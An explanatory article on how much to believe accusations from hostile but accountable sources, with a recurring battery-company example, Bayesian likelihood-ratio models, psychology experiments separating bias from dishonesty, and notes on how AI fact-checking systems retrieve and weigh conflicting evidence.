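# Hostile but Accountable Sources: How AI Systems Should Weigh Their Evidence

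## What is a hostile but accountable source?

A hostile but accountable source is a person or organisation that gains by damaging the party it describes but would face consequences if caught in a falsehood. The standard example is a newspaper that opposes the company it covers. Plaintiffs, rival firms and short sellers (investors who sell borrowed shares and profit if the price falls) also qualify, to varying degrees. Accusations against companies and governments often reach the public through such sources, partly because few other people have a reason to investigate. Judges, historians and newspaper readers have long had to decide how far to believe these sources, and AI language models now face the same decision whenever they look up a disputed claim for a user.

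Suppose a newspaper has campaigned for years against a company that makes home batteries, and its editorials call for the factory to close. The newspaper then reports that a battery failed a safety test by catching fire in the laboratory, and that managers hid the result from the regulator. A reader who knows nothing else about the company wants to know whether this happened.

The article is some evidence that a failed test exists, even though the paper is biased. The claim is specific and the company has lawyers, so if the test never took place, the paper stands to lose a libel suit and some of its readers. Its editors knew that before they printed the article. A reader who ignores the article because of the paper's bias loses that evidence.

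The opposite response, believing the story because the paper is reputable, leaves out how much the editors wanted it. People who want a company to have failed a test may read an ambiguous laboratory record as a failure, or write "hid" when they have only a gap in a regulatory filing. The paper may also have earned much of its reputation on stories about parties it had no quarrel with.

Believing something false and doubting something true both seem to be common mistakes. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) calls them "incorrect acceptance" and "incorrect rejection". Wack and Warren collected 47,899 posts on the social network X in which users asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether another post was true. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the questioned posts, and judged 51.4% of those to be true. Its verdicts are a rough measure of accuracy, though Perplexity, a rival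 system, agreed with about four in five of the sampled verdicts that it could resolve. If Grok was roughly right, people who doubted a post enough to ask about it were about as likely to be doubting an accurate post as an inaccurate one.

Astral Codex Ten's essay *Bounded Distrust* defends believing some of what a distrusted news outlet reports. Its writer, a liberal who does not trust Fox News, imagines the channel reporting a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage, and would believe the report without hesitation. The writer thinks Fox often misleads its viewers, but that inventing a shooting would put it at "the center of a giant scandal" and might force it to close. If Fox were the only channel available, a viewer who rejected everything it reported could not confirm even basic facts about the world. The argument rests on the writer's sense of what Fox would and would not do,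 not on a count of its errors, and the essay concedes that such judgements could be wrong.

### Two separate properties

A source is hostile if it gains when its audience thinks worse of the party it describes. The gain may be money, as it is for a short seller, or progress in a political campaign. Hostility is towards a particular party, so a newspaper that wants a battery factory closed may have no stake in the football club next door. Because hostility is a matter of incentive, a hostile source can be entirely honest. Psychologists distinguish bias, a slant in what a source perceives, selects or stresses, from dishonesty, a willingness to say what it believes is false.

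A source is accountable if it can expect legal consequences or a damaged reputation when someone catches it stating a falsehood. Legal accountability means that a court can order the source to pay damages or punish it in some other way. Reputational accountability means that readers, customers or colleagues who learn of the falsehood will trust the source less and may take their business elsewhere. Either kind works only if other people can identify the source and check the claim, and if the source has something to lose.

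A source can be hostile or friendly, and accountable or not, which gives four combinations. The examples all use the battery company, and a "friendly" source is one that gains when its audience thinks better of the company.

| | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile** | A newspaper that campaigns against the company | An anonymous account that attacks the company |
| **Friendly** | An auditor whom the company pays | An unsigned fan page |

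The auditor wants to keep its client, which gives it a reason to overlook trouble, but it also signs its reports, and investors can sue it if it certifies something false. A reader of a clean audit is therefore in much the same position as a reader of the newspaper's accusation, except that the auditor has a motive to favor the company. The anonymous account is harder to use because a reader has little to go on in telling whether it comes from an engineer who watched the battery burn or from someone who made the story up. The fan page's praise of the company's safety record is very weak evidence, because its owners would praise the company whatever the record was. If the page admitted that a battery had failed a test, the admission would deserve more attention, since it goes against what the owners want people to think.

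In everyday talk, people usually place sources on a single scale from trustworthy to untrustworthy. A reader who judges sources only by motive will group the newspaper with the anonymous account and dismiss both. If the reader considers only standing, they will group the newspaper with the auditor and overlook the newspaper's campaign.

Both properties also come in degrees, and the table shows only the extremes. A writer who has published under the same pseudonym for ten years has a reputation to protect, even if a court could not easily identify them.

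Accountability can also differ between claims from the same outlet. *Bounded Distrust* gives the example of a Washington Post article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln was friends with Karl Marx. The article kept mostly to statements that were literally true. It mentioned that Marx had sent Lincoln letters, for instance, but left out that presidents receive thousands of letters and that there is no evidence Lincoln read these. A few critics objected, and little came of it. The Post also reported that nobody had rigged the 2020 presidential election, a claim that every major institution was examining closely. *Bounded Distrust* argues that a conservative who distrusts the Post can reasonably doubt the first article and believe the second. On this view, trust in a claim should depend on how likely someone is to catch a falsehood in it and what would then happen to the outlet.

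### Prior odds, likelihood ratio and posterior odds

To go further than "some evidence", a reader needs a way of stating how much a report should move a belief. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, provides one. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has 7 chances in 12 of winning. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

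posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For a claim H and evidence E, the ratio is P(E | H) / P(E | not H), where "|" means "given".

The tutorial *Introduction to Bayes Rule Odds Form* applies this to a medical test. Of 100 students, 20 have a disease and 80 do not, so the prior odds of disease are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick students and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting the students gives the same answer, because 18 sick students and 24 healthy ones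 test positive, and 18 out of 42 is about 43%. The positive result more than doubles the probability of disease, but a student who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy.

The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so a test that came back positive for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would support the same conclusion. A negative result is also evidence. Sick students get one 10% of the time and healthy students 70% of the time, so the ratio is 1/7, the posterior odds are 1 to 28, and the probability of disease falls to about 3%.

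A published accusation can take the place of the test result. The true-report rate, t, is the probability that the source would publish the accusation if it were true. The false-report rate, f, is the probability that the source would publish it if it were false, either by lying or by mistake. The likelihood ratio of the report is t divided by f.

The ratio t/f lies somewhere between the extreme values implied by the two quick responses to the newspaper. Someone who ignores the article sets t/f at 1, as if the paper was just as likely to print the story whether or not anything had happened. Someone who believes it outright sets f at zero, as if the paper could never print such a story in error. In fact, the threat of a libel suit lowers f, while the editors' eagerness keeps it above zero. Finding the ratio means estimating t and f for this paper and this kind of claim.

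Separating the ratio from the prior odds is useful because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis was to begin with can still agree about how strongly it predicts the evidence. One reader may think the battery company careless and another scrupulous, but they can still agree on t and f for the newspaper, and any remaining disagreement is then about the company.

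### What a language model does when it checks a claim

The text a language model learns from may contain nothing about an accusation made last week, and what it does contain may be wrong or out of date. Developers therefore connect the model to a search engine. In retrieval-augmented fact-checking, the search engine finds documents and the model uses them to judge the claim. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides this process into retrieval, ranking and answer generation.

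Suppose a user asks whether the battery company hid a failed safety test. In the retrieval stage, the system searches for relevant pages. It may run several searches for one question, which Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds leads the model to search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The battery question might lead to searches for the company's name with "safety test", for the regulator's records, and for the company's response.

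In the ranking stage, the system cuts the pages into short passages, scores each for relevance to the question and keeps the best few. It then adds those passages to the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer. Some systems have the model explain its reasoning before giving a verdict.

In the basic version of this design, the ranking does not depend on who published a passage. The newspaper's article would score very well because it is about the exact accusation in the question. The model can allow for the paper's campaign only in the last stage, when it reads the passages, and it may then have little information about the source beyond the outlet's name. According to *MEDIAREF* (2026), a paper on background checks for news sources, automated systems often take retrieved evidence at face value, even though the sources may be outdated, incomplete or deliberately deceptive.

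Sources contradict each other fairly often. Ge and colleagues took 3,180 claims from existing fact-checking collections, turned each into a yes-or-no question and retrieved the top ten Google results. For 611 of the claims, the language model GPT-4 classified at least one page as supporting the claim and at least one as refuting it. One such claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The search returned contradictory pages from the BBC and the Mehr News Agency. Ge and colleagues treat the BBC as highly credible and Mehr as untrustworthy, so a system with information about both reputations could use it to choose between the pages. The battery case is harder because the newspaper has both a good reputation and a strong motive, and a single credibility grade can't represent both.

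A person who reads the same two or three newspapers for years learns what they are hostile to, but a model has to work with whatever outlets the search returns, on any subject. If it handles hostile sources badly, it may repeat the mistake for everyone who asks. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a survey of nine countries in which 38% of respondents said they had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 11% in 2024. Some 57% had come across AI-generated answers in a search engine. Among those who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers.

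Requests to check a specific claim are a small part of this traffic but still very numerous. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, according to the paper's abstract. In their experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

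People who read these answers can seldom allow for a source's hostility themselves. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to reports or searches without saying which, and the rest offered no evidence. A user who asked about the battery company and got an answer that named no source could not tell from it that the accusation came from a newspaper that wanted the factory closed.

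## Do people treat bias and dishonesty as different faults?

In experiments, people distinguish a biased source from a dishonest one. They trust a source less if they think it is biased, even when they are sure it is honest, but they may still make some use of what it tells them. Psychologists began to test this directly only recently, because they had either treated bias as a kind of untrustworthiness or left it out of their standard account of credibility.

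### Expertise and trustworthiness

The standard account of credibility took shape around 1950, in research on persuasion by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes a credible source as "both expert and trustworthy". Its example is an experiment by Hovland and Weiss (1951), in which people read articles on questions such as whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. Readers who thought the antihistamine article came from a medical journal were more likely to agree with it than those who thought it came from a popular magazine.

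Chanthika Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of the field kept the same two components, according to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, an experimental paper on credibility. The paper also cites a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many experiments and found that credibility has a moderate effect on attitudes. Immediately after the message, a more credible source had moved attitudes by an extra 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model.

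A "trustworthy" source can mean one that says what it believes or one whose beliefs are not slanted. A medical journal is probably more trustworthy than a popular magazine in both senses, and more expert, so the antihistamine result does not show which difference persuaded the readers. Some questionnaires also combine the two meanings. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* measured a speaker's trustworthiness with six pairs of adjectives, including both "Dishonest–Honest" and "Biased–Unbiased". A campaigning newspaper that prints only what its editors believe might score well on the first pair and badly on the second, which would give it a similar total to a source that was mediocre on both.

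A reader who doesn't distinguish between a source's faults will also make bad predictions. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, imagine a politician who keeps defending their own party's policies after they have plainly failed. Someone who decides that the politician is unreliable should expect the next statement to be false too. But if the party's next policy succeeds, the politician will praise it, and the praise will be true. To predict that, a listener has to attribute the earlier falsehoods to party bias. Because Young and de‐Wit count both sincere slant and deliberate lying for one's side as bias, their example distinguishes bias from general unreliability but not from dishonesty.

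Hovland and Weiss were interested in motives too. Earlier research had found that some messages changed opinions more after a delay than at first, which is known as the "sleeper effect". One proposed explanation was that people discount a message because they suspect the communicator's motives, then later remember the message but forget who it came from. If that is right, a reader who sensibly discounts a hostile newspaper's story may later stop discounting it after forgetting where it appeared.

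### Friends of the buyer and friends of the seller

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, separated bias from expertise and measured how people combine them. In five experiments, undergraduates at the University of Illinois judged the value of imaginary used cars. For most of the cars, they saw a "blue book" value (a standard price based on model, year and mileage) and an estimate from someone who had inspected the car for half an hour and driven it.

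The person giving the estimate was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or independent of both. Their expertise also varied, from an ordinary driver to someone who had taken a few classes in car repair to an expert mechanic. The instructions explained that the seller's friend might be optimistic about the car and that the buyer's friend might dwell on its faults. The buyer's friend is the hostile source here, since the buyer gains if people think less of the car.

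Birnbaum and Stegner treat bias as the gap, positive or negative, that a listener expects between a source's report and the truth, and expertise as how closely the source's reports follow the truth. A mechanic who always values cars $50 too low is biased but very informative, because anyone who knows about the $50 can add it back. An ordinary driver with no stake in the sale may be unbiased but still of little help.

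They compared three models of how a judge might allow for bias:

- In the "response revision" model, the judge averages the blue book value and the estimate as if nobody were biased, and then moves the answer up or down at the end. The adjustment is the same size whether the source is a mechanic or an ordinary driver.
- In the "scale adjustment" model, the judge corrects the source's figure first and averages afterwards. Bias then has more effect when the source is an expert, because the corrected figure counts for more in the average.
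- In the "weighted bias" model, the judge treats the friendship as a separate piece of information and averages it in with everything else. Bias then has less effect when the source is an expert, because the expert's estimate takes up more of the average.

In the first four experiments, 121 students each made 293 judgements. Some estimated a fair price, while others advised a buyer on the most to pay or a seller on the least to accept. In every group, the friend's loyalties affected the price more when the friend was an expert, which only scale adjustment predicts. Most individual students also showed this pattern. Of the 70 who estimated a fair price, only two behaved as the weighted bias model predicts.

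Leaving out a small term for the judge's first impression, the scale adjustment model is a weighted average:

judged value = (blue book weight × blue book value + source weight × corrected estimate) / (blue book weight + source weight)

Suppose the blue book value is $450 and the source says $500. In Birnbaum and Stegner's fit to the fair-price judgements, $500 counted as $538 if it came from the buyer's friend, because the students assumed he was talking the price down, and as $459 if it came from the seller's friend. The blue book's $450 counted as $446 and had a weight of 1. A mechanic who was the buyer's friend had a weight of 2.63, so the judged value of the car is (446 + 2.63 × 538) / 3.63, or about $513. The same calculation with the other fitted weights gives the rest of the table.

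| Who says $500 | Friend of the buyer | Friend of the seller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mechanic | $513 | $456 | $57 |
| Ordinary driver | $486 | $452 | $34 |

In the model, the judge corrects the driver's figure by as much as the mechanic's. Correcting the driver's figure changes the final price less because the judge gives that figure little weight.

The students also gave experts less weight when they were biased. An independent mechanic had a weight of 4.33, and the students gave the buyer's friend only about 60% as much, even after correcting his figure. They seem to have thought that knowing the direction of his bias was not enough to fully correct his estimate, perhaps because they could not be sure how large the bias was.

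A reader could treat a hostile newspaper in a similar way. If the paper says 40 batteries caught fire, the reader can correct that to 30 and then decide how much to rely on the corrected number. This is harder with the claim that managers hid a test result, because there is no number to correct, so the reader has to allow for the paper's hostility by giving the claim a lower probability.

These experiments can't show whether the students corrected by the right amount. The cars were imaginary and had no true value, and nobody had measured how much a real buyer's friend understates a price. The experiments also don't show whether the students thought the friends were lying. The instructions said a friend "might emphasize the car's bad points", which a friend could do sincerely.

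### Biased but honest

Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) compared bias and dishonesty in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*. Two experiments examined whether people see them as different, and three studies measured how bias affects persuasion and credibility.

Courthouse News describes one of the experiments, in which 169 undergraduates read an invented story about an Ebola outbreak in the Congo. Aid workers in the story had to send limited supplies either to the village where the outbreak began or to a larger city nearby. One of them, Roger, argued for the village. Some students learned that he had served there with the Peace Corps, and only those students found his suggestion less credible. The story presented all the aid workers as honest and competent, so these students apparently doubted his suggestion because they thought his attachment to the village had affected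 his judgement.

Across the three studies, Wallace and colleagues found that bias reduced credibility and persuasion beyond any effect of dishonesty, lack of expertise or being disliked. People who learn that a source is biased may start to suspect it of these other faults, and those suspicions alone could otherwise have explained the result.

Wallace told Courthouse News that people can still use a biased but honest source to understand one side of an issue, whereas a dishonest source "may never be that useful". A reader who considers the newspaper biased but honest would treat its article as the case against the battery company and look for the company's reply. The same reader would have less reason to finish the article if they thought the editors were dishonest.

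Roger is an easier case than the newspaper, however, because he was attached to the village but had no campaign, and nothing in the story suggested that he would lie for it. Readers who know that a newspaper wants a factory closed may well doubt its honesty as well as its objectivity. The experiments show that people can distinguish bias from dishonesty when a story is written to separate them, but not how often they do so with real news. Roger also faced no penalty for being wrong, so his case doesn't show how far accountability might make up for bias.

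Some later work has adopted the distinction. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) lists bias as a determinant of credibility alongside expertise and trustworthiness. Duane Wegener is an author of both papers, so this is not quite independent support.

Wallace, Wegener and Petty published a second paper in 2020, on sources that change their position. According to its abstract, on ExpertFile's *Laura Wallace* page, people think a biased source is less likely than an objective one to change its position. So if the newspaper dropped its campaign and reported that the factory was safe, its readers should be more surprised than if a neutral newspaper had changed its position. They could also reasonably learn more from the change, because the newspaper's bias can't explain it.

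Sources with a stake in a dispute often know more about it than anyone else. The abstract of a 2024 paper, also on the ExpertFile page, describes six studies of people who speak up for a stigmatised group. Audiences thought advocates who belonged to the group were more biased than outsiders, but also more expert on social justice issues. This may explain why earlier studies had conflicting results on which kind of advocate was more persuasive. Similarly, a plaintiff whose battery caught fire wants compensation but was also in the room when it happened.

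People may also be more forgiving of bias than of lies. According to the title of a manuscript with Levine listed on Wallace's CV, people punish false information less when it comes from biased beliefs than from dishonesty. If this holds for newspapers, a sincere but slanted error will hurt a newspaper's reputation with readers less than a fabrication will. The newspaper would then have more reason to avoid inventing a safety test than to avoid reading too much into a real one.

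### Statements against interest

If bias makes a statement less convincing, a statement that goes against the speaker's bias should be more convincing. Psychologists have tested this since 1966, when Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published an early experiment. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) review the research and the usual reasoning in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*. A politician who praises environmental protection to a room of environmentalists may be telling the truth or may be looking for votes. If the same politician opposes it in that room, listeners can rule out vote-seeking as a motive, and they tend to conclude that the politician means it.

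In a 1995 study by Joseph Priester and Richard Petty, people trusted a source more when it took an unexpected position, but they also examined its arguments less closely. Whether the arguments were strong or weak made less difference to their opinions, especially among people who do not enjoy thinking hard. A source could exploit this by making one admission against its own interest and then adding a weak claim.

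In Birnbaum and Stegner's used-car data, students seemed to show the same effect, giving extra weight to an estimate that went against the source's bias, such as a high price from the buyer's friend. But the evidence was "by no means conclusive".

Petty and colleagues then found a limit to the effect. They asked 66 students at Ohio State University to read the opening of a letter about who should get a university scholarship. In one version, the writer was a finalist himself. Readers rated his trustworthiness at 0.83 on a scale from −3 to +3 when he recommended himself, and at 1.86 when he recommended a rival.

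In the other version, the scholarships would go to a whole group. Johnston, who was Black and whose parents had not attended his university, recommended either minority students or the children of alumni. Readers were surprised when he favoured the alumni's children, but they did not trust him more. His trust rating was 0.87, against 1.36 when he favoured minority students, a difference that could be due to chance. A follow-up with 48 students, which also included a White writer whose parents were alumni, again found no gain in trust. Petty and colleagues suggest that going against one's own group can look disloyal as well as selfless. In a second experiment, with 288 students, readers paid closer attention to the arguments when the writer went against their own group.

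Many people who accuse companies are insiders, and this result suggests readers may trust them less than they deserve. An engineer who reports the battery company acts against colleagues and may be risking a career. Readers who notice only the disloyalty could trust the engineer no more than they would trust a company spokesperson. The study used students and a scholarship, though, so applying its result to company insiders is a guess.

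*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* found that people considered a source less reliable after hearing it make an unexpected claim. A surprising statement seems to raise trust only when the listener can see what the speaker lost by making it.

US evidence law relies on a similar idea. Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the hearing that someone offers as proof of what it says. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements against interest. The speaker must be unavailable to testify, and the statement must have been so damaging to their money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In criminal cases, the rule also requires corroborating circumstances for statements that expose the speaker to criminal liability.

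Suppose an engineer at the battery company, who has since died, wrote to a friend, "I signed the safety report without running the test, and my manager told me to." The first half could end the engineer's career or lead to a prosecution, while the second half shifts blame to the manager. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, partly because people often mix truth with falsehood when they confess. A court would therefore consider the two halves separately.

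The rule protects against lying much more than against honest error. For example, an engineer might sincerely take the blame, against their own interest, for a fire that a supplier's faulty part had caused.

This principle doesn't make the newspaper's accusation more credible, because the newspaper wants to damage the company. But it may support statements that the article quotes. If the article quotes a memo in which the company's own managers admit that the battery failed, that admission is against their interest. The reader then has to judge whether the newspaper quoted the memo accurately and in context, which is a narrower question than whether to believe the newspaper about the company.

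### Interests that people overlook

People do not always react to a speaker's vested interest, even when it is visible. *Beware of vested interests* showed people a claim about chocolate milk and a table of figures that supposedly supported it. The claim came from an industry lobbyist, a spokesperson for public health insurance or a university scientist. Both the lobbyist and the spokesperson had a stake in the matter, but people who understood the table suspected deception only when the lobbyist argued for chocolate milk. Their ratings of the spokesperson's integrity were about the same as those from people who had misread the table. Perhaps they were reacting to the word "lobbyist" and did not consider what a health insurer has to gain.

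People also make less allowance for an interest they share. In the last of the used-car experiments, 60 students judged the same cars three times, once for the buyer, once for the seller and once as a neutral assessor. They took about $34 off an estimate from the seller's friend when acting for the buyer, but only about $15 when acting for the seller. Birnbaum and Stegner suggest that the students saw a source on their own side as less biased.

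By the same logic, readers who already dislike the battery company will make too little allowance for the newspaper's hostility, or the company's supporters will make too much. The newspaper is equally hostile whoever reads it, so the two groups can't both be correcting by the right amount. The used-car result doesn't quite prove that the students made this mistake, because some of them may have been naming an opening price for a negotiation, not what they thought the car was worth.

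## How far should a hostile source's claim move a belief?

How far a hostile source's claim should move a belief depends on how likely the source is to be reliable and how readily it makes accusations when it is not. In a simple model that assigns one number to each, a hostile newspaper that is 90% likely to be reliable raises a 10% suspicion to about 53%. The newspaper's reliability usually matters more than its hostility, although this result depends on assumptions that real newspapers only roughly meet.

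### The Bovens–Hartmann model

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled a scientific instrument that is either fully reliable or useless. The person reading it doesn't know which. It is reliable with probability r, in which case it always reports the truth. If it is useless, it gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the facts are.

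Philosophers and psychologists have since applied the model to witnesses, and it also works for a newspaper if a positive report is an accusation. A true accusation can reach the page in two ways: the paper is reliable, or it is unreliable and accuses the company anyway. A false accusation can get there only if the paper is unreliable. The true-report rate t, the false-report rate f and the likelihood ratio are therefore:

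t = r + (1 − r)a

f = (1 − r)a

t/f = 1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

Hostility raises *a*, because an editor who wants to harm the company will tend to accuse it even without the facts. In the extreme case, *a* is 1. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as random and proposed a biased source that always gives a positive report, which is this extreme case. Accountability raises *r*, because a source that would face consequences for a falsehood has a reason to check its facts first.

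Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the battery company hid a failed safety test, and a 90% chance that the newspaper is reliable. If the newspaper is so hostile that *a* equals 1, the ratio is 1 + 0.9/0.1, or 10. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 10 gives 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 situations like this one, the accusation is true in 100 and false in 900:

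| | Accusation true | Accusation false |
|---|---|---|
| **Paper reliable** | 90 cases, all printed | 810 cases, none printed |
| **Paper unreliable** | 10 cases, all printed | 90 cases, all printed |

The paper prints the accusation 190 times, and 100 of those accusations are true.

The next table gives the likelihood ratio for other values of r and a, with the probability that the accusation is true in brackets. The prior is 10% throughout.

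| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0.5** | 3 (25%) | 19 (68%) | 99 (92%) |
| **a = 1** | 2 (18%) | 10 (53%) | 50 (85%) |

The paper gets more hostile down each column, but the ratio never quite halves. This is because a matters only when the paper is unreliable. Doubling a from 0.5 to 1 doubles f but also slightly raises t, so the ratio falls by less than half. Changes in r have no such limit. When a is 1, the ratio is 1/(1 − r), so cutting the chance that the paper is unreliable from 10% to 2% makes its accusation five times as strong.

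The limit of one half comes from starting a at 0.5, which suits an instrument that can only answer yes or no. A newspaper can print thousands of different stories. A careless paper with no interest in the company would very rarely invent this particular one, so a might be 0.01. With r at 0.9, an accusation from that paper has a ratio of 901, compared with 10 for the paper that would have made it whether or not it was true. Hostility can therefore matter much more when an accusation is specific. But an editor who wants to harm the company has many accusations to choose from, so a is probably well below 1 for any one of them.

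With a prior of 10% and *a* = 1, the accusation becomes more likely true than false once *r* passes about 0.89. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) describes training language models to apply a similar threshold, but its sources stated their own reliability, and newspapers do not.

Readers may also want to know something beyond the accusation, such as whether the batteries are dangerous. Bovens and Hartmann's full model handles this by separating a hypothesis from a testable consequence of it. Suppose dangerous batteries fail the laboratory test three times in four and safe ones fail one time in four. Even certain knowledge of a failure would then have a ratio of only 3 for the hypothesis that the batteries are dangerous. A newspaper report with a ratio of 10 for the failure would have a ratio of about 2.4 for the danger, enough to raise a 10% suspicion of danger to about 21%.

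### Trust in the newspaper changes too

The calculation so far assumes that hostility doesn't affect r. But editors may check a story less carefully when they want it to be true, and the experiments on bias suggest that readers suspect this. If hostility raises a from 0.5 to 1 and also lowers r from 0.9 to 0.8, the ratio falls from 19 to 5 and the probability from 68% to 36%. The small drop in r lowers the probability about as much as the doubling of a does.

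An accusation is also evidence about the paper that made it. Among the 190 printed accusations in the count above, only 90 came from a reliable paper. Someone who began with 90% confidence in the paper should therefore have about 47% after reading the article. If h is the prior probability of the accusation, the general formula is:

new r = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Trust in the paper falls whenever h, the prior probability that the accusation is true, is smaller than a, the probability that an unreliable paper would make it. If a is 0.5, trust falls only when the accusation seemed more likely false than true. If a is 1, every accusation lowers trust, however plausible, because an unreliable paper was certain to make it and a reliable one was not.

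The lower figure is for judging the paper's next story. The 53% already allows for the chance that the paper is unreliable, so recalculating it with r at 0.47 would count the same doubt twice.

Suppose the paper then accuses the company of bribing an inspector, and the reader would also have given this a 10% chance. If the two accusations are unrelated, the reader's confidence in the paper drops to about 8%. The bribery claim ends up at 17%, and the claim about the safety test falls from 53% to 17%. Similarly, Bovens and Hartmann found that a second positive result from the same instrument, but on a different test, can lower confidence in the hypothesis that both tests support, because the observer starts to suspect that the instrument always gives positive results.

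With a real newspaper, the fall would probably be smaller. A company that hides test results is more likely than most to bribe inspectors, so each accusation lends the other some support. The model also assumes that a newspaper is either entirely reliable or entirely useless, while real newspapers fall somewhere in between. Still, if a campaigning paper keeps publishing unlikely accusations without outside confirmation, readers should believe its earlier ones somewhat less.

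### Do people revise their trust?

People seem to judge a source partly by the plausibility of its claims. Peter Collins and colleagues tested this in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018). In one experiment, 131 people rated the reliability of sources from 0 to 10, then again after each one made a claim. One source was Michael, a clinical nurse specialist in one version and a drug addict in another. For a severe cough, he recommended either plenty of fluids or valium. Ratings rose by an average of 0.45 points after expected claims and fell by an average of 1.12 after unexpected ones.

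When 79 people recruited online did the same task, expected claims had a similar effect, but ratings fell by only 0.20 after unexpected claims, which could have been chance. In a further experiment, with 416 people, reliability was never mentioned. Participants read that Michael had said something expected or unexpected about coughs, and then that he said a new medicine prevents heart attacks and strokes. Across several such stories, people rated the second claim 0.64 points less convincing when the first was unexpected than when it was expected. They had apparently revised their view of the speaker without being asked to.

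Collins and colleagues also measured how much a claim's source affected belief in it. Among 99 people, reliable sources made claims 1.84 points more convincing, while unreliable sources made them 0.72 points less convincing. Among 79 others, reliable sources made claims 2.23 points more convincing, and unreliable sources made them 1.73 points less convincing.

The Bovens–Hartmann model can't produce those falls in belief. In that model t is never lower than f, so a report from a useless source leaves belief unchanged. The participants seem to have treated some sources as worse than useless, so that a recommendation from a drug addict counted against the remedy. More simply, they may have imagined a more credible source than a drug addict when they first rated each claim without knowing who had made it.

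The unreliable sources also differed in motive. A 2015 conference version of the paper lists an oven salesperson on commission and a used-car salesperson, who have a motive to mislead, and a five-year-old with a toy weather station, who has none. The averages therefore don't show how people respond to such a motive on its own.

### Sources that reliably mislead

*A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson 2013) describes Laputa, a computer simulation that Erik Olsson developed with Staffan Angere. In Laputa, a report can lower belief in what it asserts. A source's reliability is the probability that it reports the truth, which ranges from 1, for a source that is always right, through 0.5, for one that is no more accurate than a coin toss, to 0, for a systematic liar.

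A listener does not know the true value and so spreads their belief over the whole range. For a single report, only the average of that spread, M, matters, and the likelihood ratio is M/(1 − M). An M of 0.95 gives a ratio of 19, the same as a Bovens–Hartmann source with r = 0.9 and a = 0.5, because that source is right 95% of the time. An M of 0.25 gives a ratio of one third, so an accusation from such a source would lower a 10% suspicion to about 4%.

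A hostile newspaper rarely deserves a ratio below 1, because it would have to print the accusation more often when it was false than when it was true. An editor who wants to damage the battery company has at least as much reason to print a true accusation as a false one, and a true one is safer in court. Hostility can lower the ratio towards 1, where the article should not change the belief at all, but it gives no reason to conclude that the company is innocent.

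Readers who treat a hostile source's claim as evidence for the opposite can go badly wrong. Olsson simulated two people who argued only for what they believed and who began by leaning towards the same answer. Each distrusted the other, with an average trust of 0.38, and so took the other's arguments as evidence for the opposite view. One eventually became certain that the claim was true, and the other that it was false. Supporters of the battery company who distrusted the newspaper this much would gain confidence in the company from an accurate report of its misconduct.

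Another drawback of Olsson's formula for hostile sources is that it assumes a source is as likely to be right when the claim is true as when it is false. A newspaper with r at 0.9 and a at 1 prints every true accusation but also 10% of the false ones, and a single figure for reliability can't represent both rates. Olsson accepts that the assumption is a simplification and could be relaxed. As the models stand, the Bovens–Hartmann version suits a source that leans in one direction, while Olsson's suits one that may be lying whether the claim is true or false.

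### Limits of judging a source by its claims

In both models, the listener judges a source by whether its claims fit what the listener already believed, without ever finding out whether the claims were true. This is often all a reader can do with an unfamiliar outlet, but it works less well than one might expect.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, simulated readers who each received ten reports from one source about one claim. They varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, varied how often claims of that kind were true, and ran each combination 1,000 times. One simulated reader used Olsson's model and another used a version of the Bovens–Hartmann model, and both revised their trust after every report. A third reader kept its trust in every source fixed at about two thirds. Merdes and colleagues then compared each reader's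 final belief with the truth.

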